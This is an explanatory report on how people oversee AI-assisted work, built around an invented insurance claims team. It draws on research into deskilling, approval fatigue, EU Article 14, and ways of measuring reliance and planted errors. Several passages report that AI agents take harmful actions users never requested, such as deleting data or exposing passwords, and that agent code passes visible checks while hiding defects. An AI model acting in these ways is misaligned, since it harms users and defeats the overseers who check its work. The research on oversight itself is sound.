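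Everyone in the second experiment did three easy problems before the chatbot appeared, and their results decided who was dropped. The two groups lost similar shares of people, 11.7% with the chatbot and 12.9% without. People without the chatbot had a panel of worked examples, which disappeared when the chatbot did, so both groups lost something from the screen. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6 (p = 0.019), and the gap in skipping was no longer statistically significant. Anyone who quotes the 17-point gap should also quote the 6-point one. In the reading experiment, which also used a pretest, both gaps were statistically significant.

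A skipped problem counts as unsolved, so skipping could account for about half of the lost answers in each experiment (9 of the 17 points in the first). This is an upper limit, because people would probably have got some of the skipped problems wrong anyway. The remaining loss may come from missed practice, since people without the chatbot had worked through about a dozen fractions by themselves just before the test.

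Results also seemed to depend on how people used the chatbot. In the second experiment, 61% of the people who had it said they mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as people who never had the chatbot.

People chose for themselves how to use the chatbot, so the results don't establish that hints are safe and answers are harmful. The remaining results suggest that this choice matters a lot. The 37 people who had the chatbot but said they didn't use it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the group that never had it. Neither group had used AI, so the 12-point difference probably reflects what sort of person ignores a chatbot. The difference between people who asked for hints and those who asked for answers could arise in the same way. These two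 groups had done about equally well on the pretest, but three easy fraction problems may not reveal much. Stronger support for hints comes from a randomised experiment with high-school students, cited by Liu and colleagues, in which a tutor designed to guide students did less harm than one that simply gave answers.

Unlike these volunteers, claims handlers can't skip a claim without someone noticing. The experiments also involved only 10 to 15 minutes of AI use, with a test straight afterwards. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect would last for hours or days.

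### Skills that people never learn

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people learning something new at work. They gave 52 programmers two short tasks using Trio, a code library none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could see their code and would write the whole solution on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and then took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas behind the tasks.

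The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (p = 0.01). The paper gives the gap as 17%, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The AI group was not significantly faster either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes on their questions to the assistant. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, a skill people need to check an AI's work. People without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned.

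More than half of the programmers had been coding for seven years or longer, although The Next Web describes them as "mostly junior". The AI group scored lower on average at every level of experience, but some of those subgroups were very small. Experienced people may therefore also fail to learn something new when they use AI to do it. A claims handler with twenty years' experience, for example, might never learn the rules of a new flood policy if the model applied them from the first day.

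Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the AI group and sorted people by how they had used the assistant. The four people who had it write everything finished fastest, in about 19.5 minutes, and averaged 39% on the quiz. The seven who asked only about concepts took about 22 minutes and averaged 65%. The two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86%. These figures are at most suggestive, because the groups were small and people chose their own approach.

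In this study's first trial run, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after a stricter warning. The researchers had to move to another recruitment platform and record people's screens. An insurer that tests its claims handlers by having them work without AI for a day should expect some of them to use a chatbot on their phones.

Not every experiment finds that people do worse after using AI. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to answer an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem, some with AI and some without. They then removed the AI and asked everyone to explain the problem's root cause and recall some details. People who had used AI did no worse than the others, and those with less education did slightly better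 (by 0.17 standard deviations).

These questions were about the problem people had just worked on, so the answers show that people understood what they had sent to the boss, not that they could solve a new problem alone. That can't fully explain the milder result, because Shen and Tamkin's quiz was also about work people had just finished. Pay may have contributed, since Cruces and colleagues paid more for better answers, including those in the follow-up, while Shen and Tamkin paid a flat fee and told people to finish as fast as they could. Effort was linked to better results in Argentina, where heavy users of the AI did much better in the follow-up only if they had also worked hard on the task themselves.

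### What assisted results reveal about unaided ability

A manager who sees a handler close 32 claims a day with the model may assume that the handler is good at claims. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tested a version of that assumption by giving 124 graduates logic puzzles. In each puzzle, people used five clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with help available to some of them, then alone again. The "AI" was simulated and always right. Each request revealed the position of one object and deducted a fraction of a point. The researchers randomly assigned people a small deduction per request, a large one, or no access to the AI.

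People in all three groups got faster with practice. Those without access to help improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, those with expensive help by 1.66 and those with cheap help by 1.32. Help appears to have slowed learning rather than made people worse than when they started, but even this is uncertain because the difference between cheap help and no access is significant only by a lenient standard (one-sided p < 0.10).

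In the final phase, the three groups were about equally accurate, but people who had cheap help earlier took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had none. If the claims team followed the same pattern, the insurer would see a longer queue but no increase in wrong decisions.

Wu and colleagues then used each person's results from the middle phase to predict how they would do alone afterwards. The predictions were too high by 0.22 objects per minute for people who had asked for help, who actually averaged 3.42, and too low by 0.15 for people who had not. People chose whether to ask for help, so this doesn't show that the help caused the shortfall. But whatever the cause, a manager who judges unaided ability from assisted results will overrate the people who rely on the model most.

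The share of time people spent working before asking for help predicted how much they improved, but only barely, as the estimate's 95% interval (0.002 to 0.246) nearly includes zero. The number of requests they made did not predict improvement. If this result holds up, a log of how often handlers consult the model would be little help in identifying who is still learning. It would be more useful to know whether they form a view of the claim first.

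*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found a sharper mismatch in an experiment with a game where players try to hold as many discs as possible. Among 97 players, those who did better with AI tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31). Players who had used AI did not reliably outperform the others once it was removed, but they rated their own success more highly. The handlers' own estimates of how they would manage alone may therefore be no better a guide than their assisted results.

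### Minutes, months and years

The studies differ so much in length, and in who took part, that their percentages are not comparable.

| Study | Use of AI before or between unaided tests | People | Did they already have the skill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 10 to 15 minutes | Online volunteers | Yes, at a basic level |
| Wu and colleagues | 20 minutes | Graduates | They were still learning it |
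| Cruces and colleagues | About 20 minutes | Adults aged 25 to 45 | Varied with education |
| Shen and Tamkin | Up to 35 minutes | Programmers, many experienced | No, the library was new to them |
| Budzyń and colleagues | About three months | Very experienced doctors | Yes |
| Okumura and colleagues | Up to three years | Doctors, no beginners | Yes |

All the randomised experiments in the table lasted about an hour at most. Only the two colonoscopy studies tested professionals on a job they already knew how to do, and neither randomised which doctors were exposed to the aid. The evidence is therefore strongest on brief effects in people who are learning or practising, and weakest on whether experienced staff slowly get worse, which is what most worries an employer.

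Evidence from longer periods is limited. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use in a user's practice record were associated with slower growth in skill, except among users on the rosters of two major programming competitions. These users may have used AI to practise more rather than to avoid practice, or they may have been more able and more determined. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study lasting several weeks in which AI help made people more accurate while they had it. Their accuracy before each session's help did not detectably improve, and their accuracy on new items straight after using AI declined over the weeks.

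Most experiments from the second half of 2026 found that gains made with AI assistance don't carry over to unaided work, but not all of them found a loss of skill. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people who received feedback on how they were using an AI assistant later scored about as well unaided as people who had never had one, but no better. These experiments offer little support for an employer's hope that months of working with a good model will train the staff, apart from the results for the Japanese high detectors and the small gain among less educated people in Argentina.

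The claims handlers have had a more complete break from unaided work than anyone in the table. They may not have decided any claims by hand for months, whereas the Polish and Japanese doctors kept examining patients without the aid throughout, and the volunteers went without practice for less than an hour. The accountants in Rinta-Kahila's study are a closer match, although their system was not AI and they had gone without practice for over ten years.

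## What people need in order to stay in control

People need more than skill to stay in control of AI-assisted work. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and derive from it four conditions that an effective overseer must meet. The person must be able to avert the harm through some action (causal power). Even a claims handler with thirty years' experience lacks this power over a claim that the software pays before they open the file. The person must also know enough about the harm and about which action would help (epistemic access), be able to choose that action and carry it out (self-control), and want to do so (fitting intentions). Sterz and colleagues also argue that the first three conditions are enough to make a person morally responsible for what happens, so an insurer should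 check that a handler met all three before blaming them for a bad payment.

### Seven things to look for

The table breaks the conditions into things that a visitor to the claims team could look for, because a condition like "epistemic access" can't be observed directly.

| What a person needs | Sign that they have it | Sign that it exists only on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to stop or overrule | A handler's rejection changes what the customer gets | A supervisor routinely restores the model's figure |
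| Information to know when to | The full file opens beside the proposal, and handlers hear about errors that surface later | The screen shows an amount and an "approve" button |
| Competence to judge | Handlers decide old claims correctly without seeing a proposal | Everyone has a training certificate, but nobody has decided a claim alone this year |
| Enough time | Handlers who reject several proposals in a day still meet their target | The target assumes that they will accept nearly everything |
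| An incentive to disagree | Managers credit handlers for errors they catch | Rejecting takes a written explanation, and approving takes one click |
| Actions that they can undo | The team has recently cancelled a payment before it went out | The procedure is to ask the customer for the money back |
| A way to finish the work unaided | The team has closed real claims with the model switched off | The plan relies on software whose licence has lapsed |

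Sterz and colleagues call fake authority a "pseudo-option", where the person only seems able to influence the system. One example is a stop button that doesn't work. Another is an office that ignores the person's objections by default, which is harder to spot because the button for submitting them works.

Time is the easiest item to check with arithmetic. In the invented office, each handler gets 30 claims a day and spends 15 minutes on each, which leaves half an hour spare. Doing a claim by hand takes nearly 12 minutes longer than doing it with the model, so a handler can redo two or three claims a day before falling behind, and the whole team can redo about 50. If 2% of the model's proposals are wrong, that is 12 a day. The team has far too little time to redo every claim, but it can redo all the wrong ones if the handlers can tell which they are.

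Incentives can work against an organisation's own safeguards. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) mentions agencies that require a written justification and a supervisor's approval whenever staff override an algorithm. This could prevent careless overrides, and Green thinks researchers should test it, but it also makes agreeing quicker for a handler with a daily target. Requiring a sentence of explanation for a random sample of cases where the handler agrees with the algorithm would reduce the difference in effort. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) says that designers can't prevent every conflict of interest, but that people are more likely to want to do oversight well if the work is motivating and satisfying.

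The last two items in the table go beyond the four conditions. An action that the team can undo gives people a second chance to notice a mistake. If the insurer holds each payment overnight, a handler who has doubts that evening can still act on them. People are also more likely to dare to use the stop button if they can finish the work unaided. Suppose the model starts producing strange proposals, and a manager switches it off for a day. The team closes 360 of the day's 600 claims. It can normally close 640 a day, so clearing the other 240 alongside new claims takes six working days. That is unpleasant but manageable. A manager whose team could close nothing by hand would probably leave the model running.

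### Who acts first, and which steps need approval

Automation researchers rank working arrangements by how much the machine does before a person has a say, and call these rankings levels of automation. At the low end, the machine suggests actions and a person selects one, and at the high end it acts independently. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 software developers who use AI agents, describes a recent version by Feng and colleagues. That version has five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work and an observer only watches it.

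Wu, Wermke and colleagues planned to use the five roles in their questionnaire, but replaced them with a plain scale of autonomy after people who tried a draft found the roles difficult and slow to interpret. A claims manager might have the same trouble, partly because one job can contain several levels of autonomy. The model might read the file and draft the letter by itself, propose an amount for the handler to approve, and have no access to the payment system. Writing down each step and who acts on it is more useful than choosing one level for the whole workflow.

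The order in which the person and the model judge a claim also matters. A handler who sees the model's proposal first may let it influence how they read the file, as the intensive-care nurses seem to have done. Green reports a related effect in simulated court decisions, where people who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk and less to other considerations, without realising it. Green also cites two studies as evidence that asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion can improve the joint result, and calls this a promising direction that needs more evaluation, which seems about right.

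However, a handler who worked out every claim in full before looking at the model's proposal would close 18 a day, and the model would save no time. The insurer could instead ask for a quick first view, such as "pay about $3,000", or have each handler fully decide two claims a day before the proposal appears. Deciding two claims this way would take up most of the spare half hour, but would also give the handlers some unaided practice.

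The obvious steps to require approval for are those that nobody can reverse and those that affect people outside the office. Checking the final result can't replace these approvals. Wu, Wermke and colleagues point out that a coding agent can delete data or expose a password while producing good code, and a reviewer who reads only the code will never know. Similarly, an agent that handled claims could reach the right amount after emailing a customer's medical details to the wrong garage. When asked what would make them give agents more autonomy, developers wanted reliability, but more than half of their responses also called for firm limits on what agents can do, visible actions, or actions that someone can reverse.

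### Reviewing every case, a sample, or only the risky ones

Officially, the claims team reviews every proposal. This gives the handlers some chance of catching each wrong decision, but it spreads their attention evenly across claims for house fires and cracked windscreens.

Reviewing a random sample is much cheaper and lets the insurer estimate how often the model is wrong. If handlers carefully checked one claim in ten, they would check 300 in a five-day week. If they caught 80% of the errors in those claims, they would find about 5 a week at a 2% error rate and about 12 at 5%, so they would probably notice a rise from 2% to 5% within a week or two. But sampling doesn't protect the other 540 customers each day, about 11 of whom would get a wrong decision even at the 2% rate.

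Reviewing only risky claims puts the effort where mistakes do the most harm, as long as someone can identify those claims in advance. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the model produces a set of possible answers, large enough to contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has only one answer, the decision goes through automatically. If it has several, a person chooses among them. For example, a claim whose set contained both "pay in full" and "refuse" would deserve a handler's time. On some tasks, people restricted to the set chose more accurately than they did without that restriction.

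This method misses the claims where the model is confident and wrong, because nobody sees them. The 95% is also an average over all claims, so the model could do much worse on an unusual type of claim without changing the average much. Handlers should probably review every claim that is expensive or uncertain, plus a random sample of the rest.

### Approval fatigue

When a system repeatedly asks for permission, people pay less attention to each request. This is called approval fatigue. Coding agents have produced a lot of data on it because many of them ask before running a command.

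Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of its requests for permission. At some point, 62% of users had bypassed the permission system or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

A 97% approval rate is not by itself a sign of carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would have approved 97% of the commands if 97% were harmless. If the claims team receives 600 proposals, of which 12 are wrong, and approves 588, it may have caught all 12 errors or rejected 12 good proposals, and the approval rate alone can't show which. Green disagrees with official guidance that treats a decision as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. He argues that if an algorithm needs many overrides before anyone will trust it, the agency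 should improve it or stop using it.

To learn whether people were paying attention, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Part of that drop may be because people who click quickly see more requests and so are more likely to reach 50.

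An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands and missed 116. The testers caught only six of those 116, so adding human approval to the automated check would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic published these results to justify a product change that interrupts users less. The testers also knew they were being evaluated and weren't working on their own projects. They might have been more careful with their own files. Still, Anthropic found a difference in the same direction in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

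People who carefully review an agent's code don't necessarily review its actions as carefully. In a survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often, so awareness of the danger was evidently not enough to prevent it. The survey relies on self-reports, and the researchers did not aim for a representative sample.

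Users still supervise AI agents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to share them. Users interrupted the agent in only 4.5% of turns, but in another 45.7% they pushed back afterwards by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. A language model classified the turns, so these figures are approximate, and early adopters may object more often than most people. Anthropic's users likewise rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests.

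The 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage when they have an opinion about what is in front of them, though it doesn't measure how many dangers they caught, because users often reject a plan when they simply wanted something else. Few people still have an opinion about a shell command after seeing dozens that afternoon. Users also seem to become more selective about when they step in as they gain experience. According to The Decoder, new users of Claude Code let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users grant it more freedom. Wu, Wermke and colleagues, citing similar usage records, note that experienced users also interrupt more often.

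For the claims team, each extra approval makes the others a little less useful. Handlers might do more good by reviewing the model's windscreen rule once a month than by clicking "approve" on forty windscreen claims a day.

### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, makes human oversight a legal requirement for "high-risk" systems. These include many systems used in hiring, education, migration and access to essential services. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, in the version current in July 2026, the provider of such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

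- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it misbehaves;
- stay aware of automation bias, which the law mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

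None of this applies yet. Most high-risk systems were originally due to comply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed that date shortly beforehand, without changing the wording of Article 14. The article will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those that are part of regulated products, such as lifts or medical devices. It won't apply directly to AI in machinery, for which the Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's separate machinery rules by 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market before Article 14 applies to them are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

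Compared with the seven items in the table, Article 14 is strong on authority and information. It doesn't address whether overseers have enough time, any reason to disagree, or the ability to do the work without the system. A provider could hardly guarantee these, because they depend on the employer's targets and staffing. The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* similarly argues that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. An insurer could buy a fully compliant system and still have very little oversight because it gives its handlers 15 minutes per claim.

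### When adding a person makes things worse

There is a good deal of evidence that putting a person in control often doesn't improve the result, although everything above assumes that it does. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. That gap was 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), which is small but hard to attribute to chance.

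The average combines two very different results. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's own. Two of the tasks illustrate this difference, and both come from a single set of experiments with the same design and an equally accurate AI.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
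|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the AI. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one are equally bad at telling when the AI has made a mistake. This is quantitative evidence for Bainbridge's point that it is hard to check a decision-maker who is better than you.

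Most of those experiments predate chatbots, but newer ones show the same pattern. For *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents found and analysed 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on much less evidence, because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included AI alone. The researchers also checked only small samples of the agents' work.

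The insurer knows that its handlers get 5% of claims wrong without the model and 2% with it, but it has never measured the model alone, so it can't tell whether the handlers improve on the model's decisions. If the model alone would get 3% wrong, the handlers are preventing six bad decisions a day, but if it would get 1.5% wrong, they are adding three.

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world to assess how governments rely on human oversight. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. He found little evidence that people could provide any of these forms of oversight. London police officers who checked matches from a facial recognition system judged three times as many to be correct as actually were. American judges often overrode risk scores, but typically to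 detain people the tool had recommended releasing, and they were often harsher to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same score. Training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it.

Green thinks policies that require human oversight of algorithms can do harm, because they make a bad algorithm look safe and shift the blame to the people using it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although by his own account the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green would instead require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they adopt it, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to submit the justification to public review.

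### Other aims and other roles

Vaccaro and colleagues themselves point out that accuracy isn't the only reason to involve a person. In fields such as radiology, a rare error can be extremely harmful, and it may be worth having people who prevent those errors even if they add some smaller ones. Suppose the insurer's model alone would make nine mistakes a day, eight costing $500 each and one, on a house fire, costing $5,000. With the handlers, there are 12 mistakes costing $500 each. The handlers raise the error rate from 1.5% to 2% but cut the daily cost of mistakes from $9,000 to $6,000.

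Keeping people involved also serves aims that an error rate doesn't measure. A customer whose claim fails may be entitled to an explanation from someone who can change the decision, and the insurer needs people for the days when the model is unavailable. Green could answer that agencies talk about "accountability" when they want a scapegoat, and he would often be right. These aims justify keeping a person involved only if that person has real power and enough time, which is why the signs in the table matter. An insurer that can't show those signs shouldn't count its handlers as a safeguard.

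The other reply is that most of these experiments tested only one way of combining people and AI. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average result was positive, but with so few experiments it could easily have been chance. By 2026, with more evidence, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided the work (p = 0.031). Dividing the work is therefore worth trying, but it isn't proven to help, because the studies that did so may have differed from the rest in other ways.

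How people and the model communicate may also matter. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed how 667 people answered questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a chatbot. People working alone got 55.5% right. Working with the stronger chatbot (71% right by itself) raised their score by about 24 percentage points, and working with the weaker one (39%) raised it by about 16. They also improved on questions that the chatbot couldn't answer alone, so they can't simply have been copying.

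Riedl and Weidmann applied the same analysis to an older set of experiments, in which 1,621 people received advice and an explanation but couldn't reply. In those experiments, people with AI did worse than people alone on every item that the AI got wrong. The two sets of experiments used different people and tasks, so the conversation may not explain all of the difference. But a claims screen that shows "pay $4,000" and an "approve" button is closer to one-way advice than to a conversation, so it might help to let handlers ask the model why it ignored the second invoice.

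Sometimes the best role for a person is a task other than checking the model's work. Green notes one evaluation in which staff at a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania overrode many of their screening tool's errors, so people can catch a model's errors in some settings. Where they can't, the insurer could let the model settle windscreen claims alone, with a random sample for review, and have a handler decide every house fire claim before seeing the model's proposal. The handlers would then get out of practice with windscreen claims, so if the model were removed, the insurer would need a fallback that takes no practice, such as paying any windscreen claim below a fixed amount.

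## Measuring reliance while the model is running

Before switching the model off, an insurer can learn a good deal about how its handlers use it. The insurer can't learn much from their approvals alone, because these don't show what the handlers would have decided without the model's proposals. The simplest way to find out is to ask handlers for their own decision before they see the proposal.

### Deciding twice

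The handler reads the file and records a decision. The screen then shows the model's proposal, and the handler records a final decision, which may be the same as the first. Afterwards, someone compares both decisions and the proposal with the right answer. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) took this procedure from older research on how people use advice from other people. It is now standard. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, people decided before they saw the advice.

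Someone has to establish the right answer independently of the model, or the test might count a shared mistake as a correct decision. The insurer could ask two senior handlers to decide old claims without seeing the model's proposals.

Suppose the invented team tries this on 200 old claims and must either pay or refuse each one. The insurer has picked difficult claims, so both the handlers and the model make far more mistakes than in daily work.

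| First decision | Model's proposal | Claims (invented) | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 140 | 139 | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 1 | 9 |

After seeing the model's proposals, the handlers corrected 15 wrong decisions and changed 13 right ones to wrong. The number of claims they got right rose only from 170 to 172, so comparing only the totals would understate the model's effect on their decisions.

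### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues measure these two effects separately. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of a person's own errors that they correct after good advice:

errors corrected after good advice ÷ all errors followed by good advice = 14 ÷ 20 = 70%.

*Relative self-reliance* is the share of right answers that a person keeps against bad advice:

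right answers kept against bad advice ÷ all right answers followed by bad advice = 18 ÷ 30 = 60%.

Both ratios leave out the 150 claims on which the first decision and the proposal agreed. When a handler decides to pay a claim and the model proposes the same, nobody can tell whose judgement the handler relied on. An older method, used in ten of the 22 reviewed experiments, counts every wrong final decision after bad advice as overreliance. By that method the team over-relied on 21 of the 40 wrong proposals, but in nine of those cases the handler had already made the same mistake alone.

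The ratios are most useful when read together. These handlers switched to the model's answer 70% of the time when switching helped and 40% of the time (12 of 30) when it hurt. The difference is evidence that the handlers can tell good proposals from bad ones. If the rates were equal, their choices about when to switch would be no better than chance.

That is roughly what happened in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, in which 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Those who got plain advice had a relative AI reliance of 30% and a relative self-reliance of 72%, which means they switched 30% of the time when the advice was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong. They seem to have been reluctant to switch whether or not the advice was right, although Schemmer and colleagues take the 72% as a sign that they recognised wrong advice. Their trouble telling right advice from wrong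 isn't surprising, since they got only 55.5% of the reviews right by themselves and guessing would have got half. A second group, who also saw which words had influenced the AI, had a higher relative AI reliance of 39% (p = 0.05) and about the same relative self-reliance, at 69%.

Explanations don't always help in this way. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations made people follow the advice more often but didn't make them better at telling good advice from bad. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

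Many claims require a decision about an amount rather than a yes or no. For these, researchers use the *weight of advice*, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes this measure. A handler who first writes $3,000, sees a proposal of $4,000 and settles on $3,800 has moved 80% of the way. Whether it was wise to move that far depends on what the claim was worth.

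Collecting enough cases from daily work is slow. If each handler decides two claims a day before seeing the proposal, the team produces 40 records a day. If 2% of proposals are wrong, fewer than one record a day, on average, involves bad advice, and collecting 30 cases like those in the third row of the table would take about eight weeks. Using difficult old claims is quicker, but handlers who see the model fail on every fifth claim may trust it less than they do at work. The failure rate was even higher in Schemmer and colleagues' test, where the AI was normally right 86% of the time but was wrong on half the reviews they chose.

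### Acceptance rates and self-reports

Most claims systems already record how often handlers accept a proposal. Researchers call this the *agreement fraction*, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) pairs it with the *switch fraction*, the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the model's answer. The invented team agreed with the model on 174 of the 200 claims (87%) and switched in 26 of the 50 disagreements (52%).

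A second team could make the same first decisions and also switch 26 times, but on six claims where the model is right and 20 where it is wrong. Its agreement and switch fractions would be identical to the first team's, so a manager who had only the acceptance log could not tell the two teams apart. But its final decisions would be right only 78% of the time, which is worse than both its own first decisions (85%) and the model alone (80%).

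A low acceptance rate is just as hard to interpret. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of the replies an AI drafted for them. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. The rate may therefore reflect which messages needed a reply more than how cautious the professionals were, and it doesn't show whether the drafts they used were correct.

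Asking people how much they rely on the model is not much better. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's own ratings of their reliance explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with the AI. Opinions about safety can be even less accurate. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation in which 20 primary care doctors handled 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates, 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe, yet they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty ones without edits.

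Self-reports contain some information if the question is specific enough. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to each do six programming tasks with an AI agent. In two of the six, the agent's code passed the visible checks but contained a hidden defect. People missed 43 of the 71 hidden defects with usable results, and in 34 of those cases (79%) they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Among people who caught one hidden defect and missed the other, the thoroughness rating averaged 0.93 points higher for the one they caught. The thoroughness ratings weren't useful for comparing one person with another, because people use the scale differently.

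Activity logs can also be misleading. When people found a hidden defect, they had spent 62% of the task not typing, compared with 43% when they missed it. They may have spent the extra time reading, so software that flagged idle handlers could flag the careful ones.

### Planted errors

A *planted error* is a known wrong output that someone inserts to see whether people catch it, and withdraws before it does harm. Anthropic planted one when it slipped a dangerous command into its testers' permission requests. With planted errors, the insurer doesn't need a first decision from the handler or have to wait for the model to make a mistake.

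Suppose the insurer plants 20 wrong proposals in a week and the handlers catch 11. The catch rate is 55%, but with so few cases the 95% interval runs from about 34% to 74%. If the insurer planted 100 and the handlers caught 55, the interval would narrow to between about 45% and 64%. These intervals assume that the cases are independent, so the insurer would learn little about other mistakes by planting 20 copies of the same one. If 20 errors were split among 20 handlers, each would see only one, which is too few to judge an individual.

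The insurer has to count false alarms too, since a handler who rejected everything would catch every planted error. *EduPanel* (2026) tested experts on an AI system that rates teaching videos. They caught 44% of its planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of its correct outputs. At the same rates, handlers on an ordinary day with 12 wrong proposals in 600 would challenge about 64 proposals, and only about five of those would be wrong. The experts also didn't always act on the errors they noticed. They revised their own ratings in 21% of cases with a planted error, compared with 17% of cases where the AI was right.

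Airports have the most experience with planted errors. X-ray systems insert pictures of guns and bombs into images of real bags, a practice called threat image projection. European Union rules (EUR-Lex, 2023) forbid any hint that a fake is coming and require a message afterwards, whether or not the screener spotted it. Only authorised people may manage the system, and a named administrator is responsible for its settings. National authorities must check that the images are realistic and up to date. The system must keep each screener's results for at least a year.

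A fake gun on a screen harms nobody, but a wrong approval can send money to a customer or refuse someone who is owed it. An insurer therefore needs some safeguards that airports don't:

- The payment and letter systems must ignore a planted proposal, whatever the handler clicks.
- A senior handler settles the right decision before anyone plants the wrong one, and the customer gets the right decision without extra delay.
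- One person keeps the list of planted errors and checks every evening that none is left in the system.
- Handlers know that the insurer plants errors, but not when.

The ICO's *Human review*, part of its guidance on auditing AI, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as one option for making sure that a reviewer's input is meaningful. The ICO also expects organisations to log every override and the reason for it.

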